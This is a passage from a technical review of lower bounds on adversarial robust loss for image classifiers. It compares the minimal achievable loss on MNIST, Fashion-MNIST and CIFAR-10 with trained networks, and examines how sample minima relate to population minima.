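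García Trillos and colleagues solved the truncated problem with linear programming and with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds an entropy term to the objective and repeatedly rescales the transport plan to improve it. Dai and colleagues point out that Sinkhorn's algorithm gives approximate values, which approach the true one only as the entropy term shrinks.

### Cross-entropy

The robust cross-entropy of an example is −log q_v, because the attacker again picks the input where the true class gets the lowest probability. The constraints on q stay the same, and the objective becomes:

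minimise −Σ p_v log q_v

Bhagoji and colleagues proved this for two classes in 2021. They noted that the minimum is known in information theory as graph entropy, which Körner introduced in 1973 for a coding problem. Their algorithm for computing it starts with one value of q for all positive examples and another for all negative ones, each equal to that class's share of the examples. It then solves a linear program that either confirms these values or splits the examples into two groups, and repeats the procedure in each group. On CIFAR-10 it ran up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose convex solver, which needed more than 10,000 seconds at budgets above 5.6.

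Consider again the six points from the two-class computation, with positives at 0, 1 and 5 and negatives at 2, 3 and 9, at ε = 1. The first guess is q = 1/2 for all of them. The linear program separates the negative at 9, which has no conflicts and gets q = 1. Three of the remaining five examples are positive and two are negative, so the next guess is 0.6 for the positives and 0.4 for the negatives, which the program confirms. With natural logarithms, the minimum is

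−(3 log 0.6 + 2 log 0.4) / 6 = 0.561

The 0-1 loss of this classifier is 1 − (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 1)/6 = 0.40, although a loss of 1/3 is possible. The classifier with a loss of 1/3 gives q = 0 to the negatives at 2 and 3, so its cross-entropy is infinite. The 0-1 loss and cross-entropy therefore have different best classifiers.

The difference disappears here if one scores the classifier on its most probable class, as developers usually do with networks. The cross-entropy solution then gets every positive and the negative at 9 right, for a loss of 1/3. The same holds for any two-class dataset if ties always go to the same class. The optimality conditions for cross-entropy assign a multiplier to each conflicting pair. Scaling each multiplier by the larger q in its pair turns them into a covering whose total weight equals the accuracy of the most-probable-class rule.

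But this guarantee applies only if the classifier is at the cross-entropy minimum. Suppose that the five conflicting examples had q = 0.49 for positives and q = 0.51 for negatives. The cross-entropy would be 0.581, only 0.020 above the minimum. If we took the most probable class as the prediction, however, the classifier would get all three positives wrong and have a 0-1 loss of 1/2 instead of 1/3. A classifier can therefore be close to the minimum cross-entropy and still be far from the best robust accuracy.

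For two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the attacker's best shift is the same under both losses. The best classifier for cross-entropy is then a logistic function of a linear score.

### A result for general losses

García Trillos and García Trillos extended the transport approach in October 2025 to any convex loss and any number of classes. For cross-entropy and a fixed budget, their result combines the constraints of the conflict hypergraph with the logarithmic objective above. Much of this extension was already available for finite datasets, although they describe earlier work in this framework as restricted to the 0-1 loss. Bhagoji and colleagues had treated cross-entropy with two classes, and Dai and colleagues noted in 2023 that their constraints work for any loss that falls as the probability assigned to the true class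 rises. The 2025 theorem also covers continuous distributions and losses that depend on the other classes' probabilities, such as the quadratic loss, which is the squared distance between the classifier's output and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

García Trillos and García Trillos also studied a family of losses between 0-1 loss and cross-entropy. If the true class has probability v, the loss is

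ℓ_α(v) = (1 − v^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

At α = 0 this is the 0-1 loss, 1 − v, and as α approaches 1 it becomes −log v. In the six-point example, the best q for the conflicting positives is 0.6 for cross-entropy and 0.69 at α = 1/2, and it approaches 1 as α falls to 0. For any given v, the loss rises with α, so the minimum for a smaller α is a lower bound on the minimum for a larger α. The 0-1 minimum is therefore a lower bound on robust cross-entropy, but a weak one. For the six points it is 1/3, while the minimum robust cross-entropy is 0.561.

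In the first of their small numerical tests, they drew 20 points for each of three classes from Gaussian distributions in the plane. At ε = 1, the best classifiers for 0-1 loss and cross-entropy differed most near the boundaries between classes. At large budgets the attacker could make all the classes indistinguishable, and the minimal cross-entropy levelled off at log 3, or about 1.10, the loss of a classifier that gives each class a probability of 1/3.

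The other test used 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and allowed at most two or at most three classes to interact. Including triples raised the lower bounds, but only slightly at small budgets, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ∞ the minimum rose in steps, because the distances between images cluster around certain values. At large ℓ∞ budgets the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy within its iteration limit, even with only 200 images. García Trillos and García Trillos suggest using an intermediate loss in such cases. They ran one with α = 0.75, whose minimum is still a valid bound on cross-entropy and is tighter than the one from the 0-1 loss.

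## How trained networks compare with the minimum

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal worked on three studies, published in 2019, 2021 and 2023, that compare the minimal adversarial loss with the losses of trained networks. The networks were typical of those years, and developers have since trained more robust ones. The images come from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and budgets are ℓ2 distances unless another norm is given. The researchers mostly measured both losses on training images, so the gap to the minimum usually combines the expressiveness and optimisation gaps and leaves out generalisation.

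| Paper | Task | Training images | Networks | Attack used to measure the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 | Classes 3 and 7 | 2,000 per class | Three-layer network; ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 | Classes 3 and 7 | 5,000 per class | ResNet-18 and some larger ones | AutoAttack |
| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | Three classes, then all ten | 1,000 per class, then the full sets | Small network for MNIST; WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-10 | APGD |

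ResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network, a common design for image classifiers. WRN-28-10 is a much wider residual network with 28 layers. AutoAttack runs several strong attacks in turn, including APGD, a form of projected gradient descent with an automatic step size.

### Two classes in 2019

Classes 3 and 7 are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and trainers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Without an attacker, the networks labelled 99.9% of the digits and clothes correctly, and 97% of the cats and horses. Bhagoji and colleagues found that under attack, the gap between the networks' loss and the minimum grew with the attacker's budget and was widest on CIFAR-10.

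Adversarial training no longer converged when the budget exceeded ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues believe that a large share of the perturbed images lie close to the boundary between the classes at these budgets, which makes the problem very hard.

The minimum fits this explanation for the first two datasets. In the 2021 paper, which used more images, collisions between 3s and 7s first become substantial at about ε = 3. At ε = 4.6, dresses and trainers collide so often that the minimal cross-entropy is 0.305. By comparison, a classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693. But on CIFAR-10, the minimum stays at zero until about ε = 4. Training broke down at well under half that budget, when the attacker could not yet make any cat in the training set identical to any horse.

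The attacker also needs a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Going by the minimum loss, cats and horses should be the easiest of the three pairs to classify robustly, but they were the hardest for the networks. Collisions between training images therefore cannot explain why the CIFAR-10 network failed.

The minimum was even less informative for ℓ∞ attacks, because it was almost always zero. Two images collide under ℓ∞ only if no pixel value differs by more than 2ε, so a single pixel that is black in one digit and white in another prevents a collision until ε reaches 0.5. At that budget the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the minimum is 1/2. Adversarial training was effective up to ε = 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the minimum stayed at zero up to ε = 0.2, while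 the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1.

### Cross-entropy in 2021

The choice of loss function might have explained the 2019 gap, because the networks were trained to minimize cross-entropy but compared on 0-1 loss. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore compared the networks' cross-entropy with the minimal cross-entropy.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training came close to the minimum. At ε = 5.0 on Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 had a training loss of 0.451 and the minimum was 0.401, so almost nine tenths of the loss was unavoidable on those images. The smaller 2019 network had stopped converging at a slightly smaller budget, so its failure was probably due partly to the network or its training, and not only to collisions.

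The gap in 0-1 loss was much larger. The six-point example showed how this can happen. But some gap remained even in the loss the networks were trained on, so Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that the mismatch between the two losses cannot be the only cause.

The table gives their cross-entropy figures for Fashion-MNIST. (The paper's caption for the soft-label results calls them accuracies, but they are losses.)

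| Network and labels | Training, ε = 4.6 | Test, ε = 4.6 | Training, ε = 5.0 | Test, ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary labels | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| ResNet-18, clipped soft labels | 0.326 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary labels | – | – | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| ResNet-101, ordinary labels | – | – | 0.422 | 0.425 |
| Minimum on the training set | 0.305 | – | 0.401 | – |

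The training loss of ResNet-50 is 0.387, below the minimum of 0.401, so the attack probably underestimated the loss. A likely reason is that AutoAttack searches for misclassified inputs, and an input that is only just misclassified can have a much lower cross-entropy than the worst input in the neighbourhood. The same problem could affect the other networks in the table. A better attack could only widen the gap between the trained networks and the minimum, so the evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is small.

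TRADES did worse than standard adversarial training on both datasets, although earlier work at smaller budgets had found it more robust. The poster by Bhagoji and colleagues shows TRADES with weights of 1 and 6 on the term that keeps predictions stable under attack. In the 2023 experiments with three classes, TRADES did better on MNIST, so neither method was consistently closer to the minimum.

Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, did not help either. Bhagoji and colleagues tried more than 15 and saw no significant drop in loss compared with ReLU, the standard choice. On MNIST at ε = 3.0, ReLU gave a training loss of 0.106 and a test loss of 0.236. Leaky ReLU had about the same training loss (0.103) but a higher test loss (0.348). Three others had training losses between 0.704 and 13.0, worse than the 0.693 of a classifier that always gives both classes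 equal probability.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.0, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the training loss fell to zero with both adversarial training and TRADES, but the test loss was around 1 and robust test accuracy was just above 50%. At ε = 2.0, robust test accuracy was below 50%. They describe the networks as very far from the minimum of zero at both budgets, but that minimum is for the training set, and at ε = 1.0 the networks reached it there, at least as measured with the attack used. If so, the whole test loss at ε = 1.0 is a generalisation gap, which fitting the training set better could not reduce. The paper does not state how many classes this experiment had. If there were two, as in the rest of the paper, an accuracy just above 50% is barely better than guessing.

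### Three and ten classes in 2023

Dai and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on the digits 1, 4 and 7 and on CIFAR-10's planes, birds and ships. The CIFAR-10 network's robust loss, mentioned at the start, stayed near 0.6, while the minimum was close to zero. Guessing among three equally common classes gives a loss of 0.667, so the network had learned very little that survived the attack, even though it had tens of millions of weights to fit only 3,000 images.

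They concluded that robust training is harder with more classes, because the gap was much larger than in the two-class experiments. Part of that increase arises because guessing has a higher loss when there are more classes. When training fails completely and the minimum is zero, the gap equals the loss of guessing, which is 0.5 for two classes, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. Adversarial training also failed on cats and horses in 2019, but the gap was smaller. Showing that extra classes make training harder would require comparing the networks with guessing as well as with the minimum, while keeping the network and the number of images fixed.

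The gap was also large on the full ten-class training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, including at small budgets. The trained networks had a much higher loss than even the Caro–Wei upper bound on the minimum, so loose bounds cannot explain the gap.

Simple classifiers sometimes attain the minimum. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points for each of three classes from round Gaussian clusters in the plane, with centres at distance 3 from the origin. They divided the plane into three equal sectors, one per class. This rule matched the minimum up to ε = 2.5 for tight clusters and ε = 2.3 for wider ones. Neighbouring centres are about 5.2 apart, so the rule stayed optimal almost to the budget of about 2.6 at which an adversary could move two centres to the same point. At larger budgets the best classifier gives many points a probability of about one half, which a hard rule cannot do, so the gap there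 is an expressiveness gap.

### Attacks, certificates and the size of the gap

Attacks can miss errors, so the true gaps are at least as large as the measured ones. This hardly matters for the three-class CIFAR-10 network, because its loss was already near that of guessing. It matters much more on Fashion-MNIST, where the measured gap is small but the true gap could be larger.

Certificates err in the opposite direction and make the gap look too large. Suppose the minimum is 0.05, an attack finds a robust loss of 0.30, and certificates show that the robust loss is at most 0.55. The true gap is then between 0.25 and 0.50. The two measurements bracket the gap only if they come from the same network, images and budget.

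Dai and colleagues took the best certified results from a public leaderboard. The last column below gives the loss of guessing.

| Dataset | Budget | Best certified loss | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

They give the minimum as zero in all four cases. Zero is slightly too low for MNIST at ε = 2, where their own figure for the digits 1, 4 and 7 is 0.0045, so the minimum for all ten digits must be at least 0.001. More seriously, they do not state which images the leaderboard figures cover. If these are test images, as is usual on leaderboards, the differences include a generalisation gap. The certified figures therefore show how far developers were from *proving* robustness close to the minimum, but they are weak evidence about how well the networks fitted their training data.

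### Distances between the classes

The minimum is zero at the usual budgets because the classes are far apart. Dai and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class and averaged these distances within each class. The averages range from 4.33 to 7.07 on MNIST and from 8.22 to 10.91 on CIFAR-10. The neighbourhoods of two images start to overlap when the budget reaches half the distance between them, so a typical CIFAR-10 image first overlaps with another class at a budget between 4 and 5.5.

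Many of the tests on the CIFAR-10 networks above used budgets of 1 or 2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a distance of 8.22 means two images differ by about 0.15 per value (as a root mean square). An attacker with ε = 1 can change each value by about 0.018 on the same measure. Even if the attacker moves both images towards each other, that budget covers only about a quarter of the distance between them.

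The averages do not show the exact ε at which the minimum rises above zero, because that depends on the closest pair of images. Nor do they show how quickly it rises afterwards. The digit 1 has the smallest average distance on MNIST, 4.33, so a typical 1 already collides with some other digit at ε = 2.2. Yet at ε = 3, no pair that includes the digit 1 is among those with the highest minimal loss. One plausible reason is that many 1s collide with the same few images of other digits. A classifier could then get all the 1s right by misclassifying only those few images, so the minimal loss would be low despite the small distances.

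Dai and colleagues also made heat maps of the minimal loss for every pair of classes. Only a few pairs had high losses. On MNIST, these were 4–9 and 7–9. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, bird–deer had the highest loss, followed by bird–frog and deer–frog. Deer, birds and frogs also have the smallest average distances to their nearest neighbours in other classes, at 8.22, 8.48 and 8.72. The distances for cats and dogs are larger, at 9.93 and 10.04, although one might expect that pair to be the most easily confused.

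The ℓ2 distance compares images pixel by pixel, so a bird and a deer against similar backgrounds can be close even if the animals look nothing alike. The heat map is therefore a poor guide to which classes a network will confuse at a small budget, where every pair may have a minimum of zero. It is more useful at large budgets. If a network often mistakes 4s for 9s at ε = 3, some of those errors are unavoidable, but errors on a pair with a minimum near zero are due to the network or its training.

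### Using the minimum in training

Researchers have also tried to train better networks with the optimal probabilities q that come out of the computation of the minimum.

In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues trained networks using the best classifier's probabilities as soft labels. Ordinary labels set the target probability of the true class to 1, which a network cannot reach for two colliding images at once. Because the best classifier favours the wrong class for some images, its probabilities would train the network to misclassify them. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore clipped the labels by setting a lower limit on the probability of the true class.

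Clipped soft labels lowered the training loss of ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST from 0.451 to 0.419 at ε = 5.0, closing almost two thirds of the measured gap to the minimum. At ε = 4.6 they lowered it from 0.349 to 0.326, closing about half of the gap. Test losses fell by similar amounts, and on MNIST the labels also improved the 0-1 loss at some budgets.

This experiment gives rare evidence about the cause of a gap. Both networks had the same architecture, so ResNet-18 could have reached the lower loss, but ordinary training did not find the weights that achieve it. If the attack was equally effective against both networks, at least 0.032 of the 0.050 gap at ε = 5.0 was an optimisation gap. The larger networks also suggest an optimisation gap. ResNet-101 can represent anything that ResNet-50 can, because its extra blocks can pass their input on unchanged, but its training loss was higher (0.422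 instead of 0.387). Better optimisation should have removed that difference, unless the attack missed more of ResNet-50's loss.

When no images collide, however, the best classifier gives every image's correct class a probability of 1, so the soft labels are identical to the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 classes 3 and 7, no images collide at budgets up to about 4, so soft labels could not have helped the networks that failed at 1.5 or 2.

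The labels also depend on the loss function. García Trillos and García Trillos found that the solutions for 0-1 loss and cross-entropy differed most near the boundaries between the three Gaussian classes, where cross-entropy seemed to give more weight to each point's own label. A developer who wants soft labels would have to choose between the two solutions for the images where the labels matter.

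Dai and colleagues instead tried training without the hard images, dropping every one with q below 1 on the grounds that even the best classifier could not get it right. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, this raised the loss over the whole training set, including the dropped images, from 0.57 to 0.64.

There are two reasons not to read much into this failure. First, if the minimum was near zero at ε = 3, as it is for cats and horses, there were few hard examples to drop, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain the difference. Second, the choice of hard examples can be arbitrary. When two images collide, one optimal classifier may fail on the first under attack and another on the second, so not every optimal classifier necessarily fails on an image with q below 1. In the six-point example at ε = 0.5, a classifier can attain the minimum by failing on either the positive at 1 or the negative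 at 2.

Dai and colleagues also compared three sizes of wide residual network on planes, birds and ships. The larger networks had a lower training loss at ε = 1, the smallest budget plotted, but generally not at larger budgets. This could be because the optimiser failed at every size or because all three networks were too small. The soft-label result favours the first explanation for Fashion-MNIST, but it comes from a two-class problem where training was already close to the minimum.

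### What developers could learn from the comparisons

At small budgets, developers could have worked out from the distances alone that the minimum is zero. Most of them probably expected it. A person can usually still recognise a photograph after a change that small, so it was reasonable to assume that some function could classify it correctly. The calculation confirmed this for the training images and ruled out collisions as the reason training on CIFAR-10 broke down at ε = 1.5.

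Once images collide, the minimum provides information that is hard to get any other way. No method could lower the cross-entropy on the dresses and trainers below 0.401, so a network that measured 0.451 on those images could improve by at most 0.050. Without the minimum, a developer who knew only that guessing gives 0.693 might have concluded that there was a lot left to gain. Comparing ResNet-50's loss with the minimum also revealed a faulty measurement, which nobody could have detected from the loss alone.

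But for CIFAR-10, the budgets where the minimum is informative hardly overlapped with those where training worked. For cats and horses, the minimum rises above zero at about ε = 4, but the networks in these papers already performed badly at ε = 2 or below. They fitted the training images perfectly only at ε = 1, and even then they failed on about half of the test images.

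## From the training set to unseen data

Better training might have prevented some of the CIFAR-10 networks' errors on test images at ε = 1, but others may have been unavoidable even though the sample minimum was zero. A sample minimum reflects only collisions between examples in the sample, and on average it underestimates the minimum for unseen data.

### Why a sample gives too low a minimum

For a sample S of n random examples, let R_S(f) be the average robust loss of a classifier f on S, and let R\*_S be the lowest such loss over all classifiers. Then R\*_S ≤ R_S(f) for any fixed f. If we average both sides over all the samples we might have drawn, the right-hand side becomes R(f), the robust loss of f on the whole distribution. This holds for every f, including classifiers whose loss is as close as we like to the population minimum R\*, so

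E[R\*_S] ≤ R\*

The expected sample minimum also never falls as the sample grows. If f is the best classifier for a set of n + 1 examples, its loss on that set is the average of its losses on the n + 1 subsets that each leave out one example. On each subset, f does no better than the best classifier for that subset, so the minimum for n + 1 examples is at least the average of the subsets' minima. Averaging over random samples gives the result. Neither argument uses the form of the loss function, so both apply to cross-entropy as well as 0-1 loss.

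If every example is the same image and each label is a fair coin flip, the population minimum is 0.5. The expected sample minimum is 0 with one example, 0.25 with two and about 0.46 with 100. An individual sample's minimum can fall as the sample grows. For example, adding a seventh point that conflicts with none of the six points on a line lowers the minimum at ε = 1 from 2/6 to 2/7.

For the coin-flip image, the sample minimum is eventually right because the same input keeps recurring. Continuous inputs never repeat, so without an attacker the sample minimum is 0 for a sample of any size. For the two one-dimensional Gaussians with means ±2, the population minimum at ε = 0 is 0.023. A positive budget fixes this in one dimension, where new points soon land close to old ones. In high dimensions, points can stay far apart in any sample anyone could collect.

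### Coin flips on a sphere

Let the inputs be uniform on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, and let each label be a fair coin flip. The input carries no information about the label, so the population minimum is 1/2 at every budget, including zero.

Now draw 1,000 examples of each class and set ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Two examples u and v collide if they are at most 1 apart. Since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, this means u·v ≥ 1/2. For random points on a sphere in d dimensions, a standard bound is

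P(u·v ≥ t) ≤ exp(−dt²/2)

With d = 1,000 and t = 1/2, the probability is at most e⁻¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. There are a million pairs of examples from opposite classes, so the chance of at least one collision is below 10⁻⁴⁸, and the sample minimum is almost certainly 0. A developer would need more than 10²⁷ examples per class to expect a collision.

Two of these points are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair from opposite classes is about 1.3 apart. The sample minimum therefore stays at 0 until about ε = 0.65, then climbs to nearly 1/2 by ε = 0.7. This curve reflects only the distances between random points, so it doesn't show that the classes are perfectly separable up to a budget of 0.65.

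A better calculation on the same 2,000 examples would not help. Suppose someone once drew a trillion points from the sphere, gave each a permanent label by coin flip, and now draws all examples from that list. At ε = 0.5 these points almost certainly have no collisions either, so here the population minimum is 0. But unless the sample contains the same point twice, which has a probability of about two in a million, it follows exactly the same distribution as a sample from the original setup. No method can tell from such a sample whether the population minimum is 0 or 1/2. Any estimate has to assume something about the distribution, such as how smoothly the labels vary between nearby inputs.

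Image datasets differ from this example because people mostly agree on what a photograph shows. Still, the example means that a sample minimum of zero is not by itself evidence that new inputs can be classified robustly.

### How much the sample size matters in practice

For two Gaussian classes, the population minimum can be calculated exactly and compared with the sample minimum. Bhagoji and colleagues did this in 2021 for cross-entropy. They drew the variance of each feature uniformly between 0 and 1 and set its mean to ±C times the variance divided by √d, where d is the number of features and C controls the distance between the classes. The two minima were close in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions the sample minimum stayed at zero over budgets where the population minimum had already risen. They concluded that the gap grows with the dimension and that sample minima should be interpreted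 with care, especially when there are few examples.

The effect can be large. When C = 3, the two class means are about 3.5 apart. An attacker with a budget of about 1.7 or more can shift both classes towards each other until they coincide, and no classifier can then beat guessing. But two examples of opposite classes are typically more than 10 apart, mostly because of random variation in the 100 features. With 1,000 examples per class, the sample minimum is very likely still zero at a budget of ε = 3.

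There is no formula for the population minimum on images, but one can compute the sample minimum on subsets of different sizes. Bhagoji and colleagues did this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for three pairs of classes (3 and 7, 1 and 9, and 2 and 8). The minimum rose with the number of examples in every case, but the share of opposite-class pairs that collide hardly depended on the sample size, so a small sample is enough to estimate that share.

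These two findings are consistent. Suppose 0.1% of pairs collide at some budget. With 100 examples per class, there are 10,000 pairs and about 10 collisions, so the minimum is at most 10/200, or 0.05. With 5,000 per class, there are 25,000 collisions, an average of five for each example. If the collisions were spread evenly, almost every example could be matched with a conflicting one, and the minimum would be close to 1/2. In real data, some images have far more conflicts than others, so the minimum rises more slowly.

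Dai and colleagues give figures for the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST. The test set has about 1,000 images per class, and the full training set has about 6,000 per class.

| Budget | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| ε = 2.5 | 0.0260 | 0.0193 | 0.0149 |
| ε = 3 | 0.1098 | 0.0877 | 0.0773 |
| ε = 3.5 | 0.2587 | 0.2283 | 0.2181 |
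| ε = 4 | – | 0.4083 | 0.3987 |

At ε = 3 the minimum is 0.110 on the full training set, 0.088 on the smaller one and 0.077 on the test set. The test set's minimum is lower because the set has fewer images, and it is close to that of a training subset of the same size. It therefore doesn't show that new digits are easier to classify robustly. Sample size has the largest relative effect where the minimum is low. Going from 1,000 images per class to the full training set more than doubles the minimum at ε = 2 but raises it by only 13% at ε = 3.5.

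These numbers do not show where the population minimum lies, but they do limit how low it can be. Replacing one example changes the minimal 0-1 loss on a sample by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on quantities of this kind, the following therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R\* ≥ R\*_S − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

If we treat the roughly 19,000 training images of 1s, 4s and 7s as independent draws, the population minimum at ε = 3 is at least 0.10 with 95% confidence. So after a small correction, the sample minimum is a sound lower bound on the population minimum, although it is a poor estimate of it.

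The robust loss of any classifier is an upper bound on the population minimum, and a developer can bound that loss by certifying the classifier on new images. The lower and upper bounds can be far apart. For the coin flips on the sphere, they would be 0 and 1/2.

### Fit to the training data

Dai and colleagues compute their minimum on the training set because they want to measure how well existing training methods fit that set. This is their reply to the complaint that they use the wrong data.

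The sample minimum is the right quantity for measuring the expressiveness and optimisation gaps, because both are defined on the training set. If a network has a robust loss of 0.6 on 3,000 training images that some classifier could label perfectly, it has failed to fit them, whatever the population minimum is.

But the reply does not justify treating the whole gap as room for more robustness, since robustness matters on inputs the developer has not seen. On the sphere, a lookup table would close the gap completely and still be wrong on half of all new examples. Dai and colleagues allow for this in their conclusions, where they write that closing the gap "while maintaining generalization capabilities" may make models more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, where ResNet-18's training and test losses were almost equal, the better fit from clipped soft labels carried over to test images. On CIFAR-10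 at ε = 1, the training data left no room for a better fit.

### Statistical theory for the population minimum

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon found that the usual attacker, who can move an input by up to ε and no further, makes it very hard to prove that the sample minimum approaches the population minimum at a known rate.

Two distributions can be very close and still have very different minimum losses. In the three-class example, moving one of the three points very slightly away from the others lowers the minimum from 2/3 to 1/3. This rules out a general proof by the standard approach, which would show that the sample distribution gets close to the true one and then that close distributions have similar minima. The example is not a case where larger samples fail to give the right answer, because sampling would not move the points. Distributions very close to a given one can have a much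 lower minimum, but not a much higher one.

Kim and Kwon therefore replaced the fixed budget with a gradual penalty. Their attacker may move an input any distance, but a penalty such as (distance/ε)^p, for some p > 1, is subtracted from the classifier's loss. As p grows, this attacker approaches the usual one. They proved two central limit theorems for the gradual penalty, which describe how the minimum varies from sample to sample when n is large.

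In the first theorem, the sample minimum is normally distributed around its expected value, with a width that shrinks as 1/√n. The proof requires a dual optimisation problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon established for two classes under further conditions on the distributions. Because the theorem is centred on the expected sample minimum, it does not limit how far that expectation lies below the population minimum. They call the result "only partially satisfactory" for this reason. On the sphere with the usual attacker, practically every sample gives a minimum of exactly 0, so there is almost no variation but the error is still 1/2, and a narrow confidence interval of this kind can miss the population minimum.

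For the second theorem, Kim and Kwon add random noise to every input, such as Gaussian noise of a fixed size, and show that the minimum for the noisy sample varies around the minimum for the noisy population. Noise cannot lower the population minimum, because a soft classifier could add the same kind of noise to the original inputs itself. The noisy population minimum is therefore an upper bound on the original one, and the gap between them depends on the noise.

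Kim and Kwon also bounded how much worse a classifier can do on the population if it is the best one for a sample rather than for the population. For a sample of n examples in d dimensions, with d at least 3, the expected difference shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d). MNIST images have 784 pixels, so halving the bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, and Kim and Kwon give a version of the bound that uses the data's effective dimension. Even with an effective dimension of 20, halving the bound would take about a million times as many examples. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error may shrink much faster, but in practice the bounds can't be used to infer the population's minimal loss from an image dataset.

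### Ambiguous labels

The conflict graph treats every label as certain, but some photographs are ambiguous. A small picture of an animal's back, for example, could show a cat or a dog. Zhang and Sun (2024) point out in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images for a dataset called CIFAR-10H, more than a third of the images did not get a single fixed label. If the same image could belong to either of two classes, some error is unavoidable even without an attacker. A dataset that contains the image only once, with one label, does not show this.

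Zhang and Sun tried to calculate the resulting limit on certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right with a proof of robustness. They first estimated the distribution of each class by placing a small bump of probability on every example and adding up the bumps, a method called kernel density estimation. They then blurred each distribution by spreading the probability at every point evenly over its neighbourhood. Using the best classifier for the blurred data, they counted as errors all inputs within the budget of its decision boundary and the mislabelled share of the rest.

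For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, they obtained a maximum certified accuracy of 67.49%. The best published result had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so by this estimate it could improve by at most 4.65 percentage points. Collisions between training images would not rule out 100% accuracy at such a small budget. For cats and horses, for example, the minimal adversarial loss is zero up to a budget of 0.2, which is about 25 times larger.

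The calculation does not establish the lower ceiling, which would be important if it were reliable. Blurring the data is equivalent to a random attack, so the ordinary Bayes error of the blurred distribution is a valid lower bound on robust loss. The second step then adds an attacker to data that the blurring has already perturbed. It also fixes the decision boundary in advance, although another classifier might have a better one.

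The two Gaussians with means ±2 show that Zhang and Sun's formula can overstate the unavoidable loss. At ε = 1, the formula gives 0.195, but a cut-off at zero attains the true minimum of 0.159. The Bayes error of the blurred data is 0.041, a correct but weak lower bound. The 67.49% figure is therefore an estimate of what one particular kind of classifier could do, and a better classifier might exceed it.

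The density estimates add more uncertainty. With 3,072 pixel values per image and 5,000 images per class, the result depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Very narrow bumps leave the images as separate as they are in the conflict graph, and wide ones make the classes overlap by construction. The sphere example showed that an assumption like this choice of width is unavoidable, and the data cannot confirm it.

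Moons is an artificial dataset with two features and a known distribution, so density estimates are not an issue. The formula gave a maximum of 85.72% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, and Zhang and Sun trained a network with a certified accuracy of 84.24%. The agreement suggests that the formula can be close to the truth for simple data, though it is not a proven bound.

Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition, under which a classifier is robust at an input only if every possible label of every point in the neighbourhood is the same. An image that 99% of people would call a cat could never count as robust. On Moons, certified accuracy under this definition fell from 84.24% to less than 0.00001%. This drop is a poor guide to robust loss as usually defined, which a 1% chance of a different label raises by at most one percentage point.

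Their estimates of the ordinary Bayes error are more useful here. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, these lie between 3.1% and 5.2%. An attacker cannot make the problem easier, so if the estimates are right, the population minimum is at least that high at every budget, including the small ones where the sample minimum is zero. Ambiguous labels would then account for a few percentage points of the robust loss on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracy of 62.84% implies that the population minimum at 2/255 is no higher than about 37%, apart from sampling error, which still leaves a wide range of possible values.

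### Robust generalisation

A network can do badly on new images even when the population minimum is zero, because it has had too few examples to learn from. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues showed for a simple Gaussian model that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training method. Bhagoji and colleagues note that research of this kind analyses how far a learned classifier is from the minimum, so it complements research on the minimum itself.

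In one version of the Gaussian model, each example has 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other and a standard deviation of 5. The attacker may change every feature by up to 0.5. A single feature barely distinguishes the classes, but all the features together separate them almost perfectly. The best classifier weights all features equally, and its loss is practically zero even under attack.

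Now suppose that a developer does not know the means, and instead flips the sign of the training examples from the negative class and uses the average of all the examples as weights. With one example, the classifier is right on more than 99.99% of unperturbed inputs, because the random errors in its weights largely cancel. Under attack, it is wrong almost every time, because the attacker can exploit each weight separately, including those that are large only by chance, so the errors add up. With ten examples, the errors in the weights are smaller and the robust loss drops to about 0.4%.

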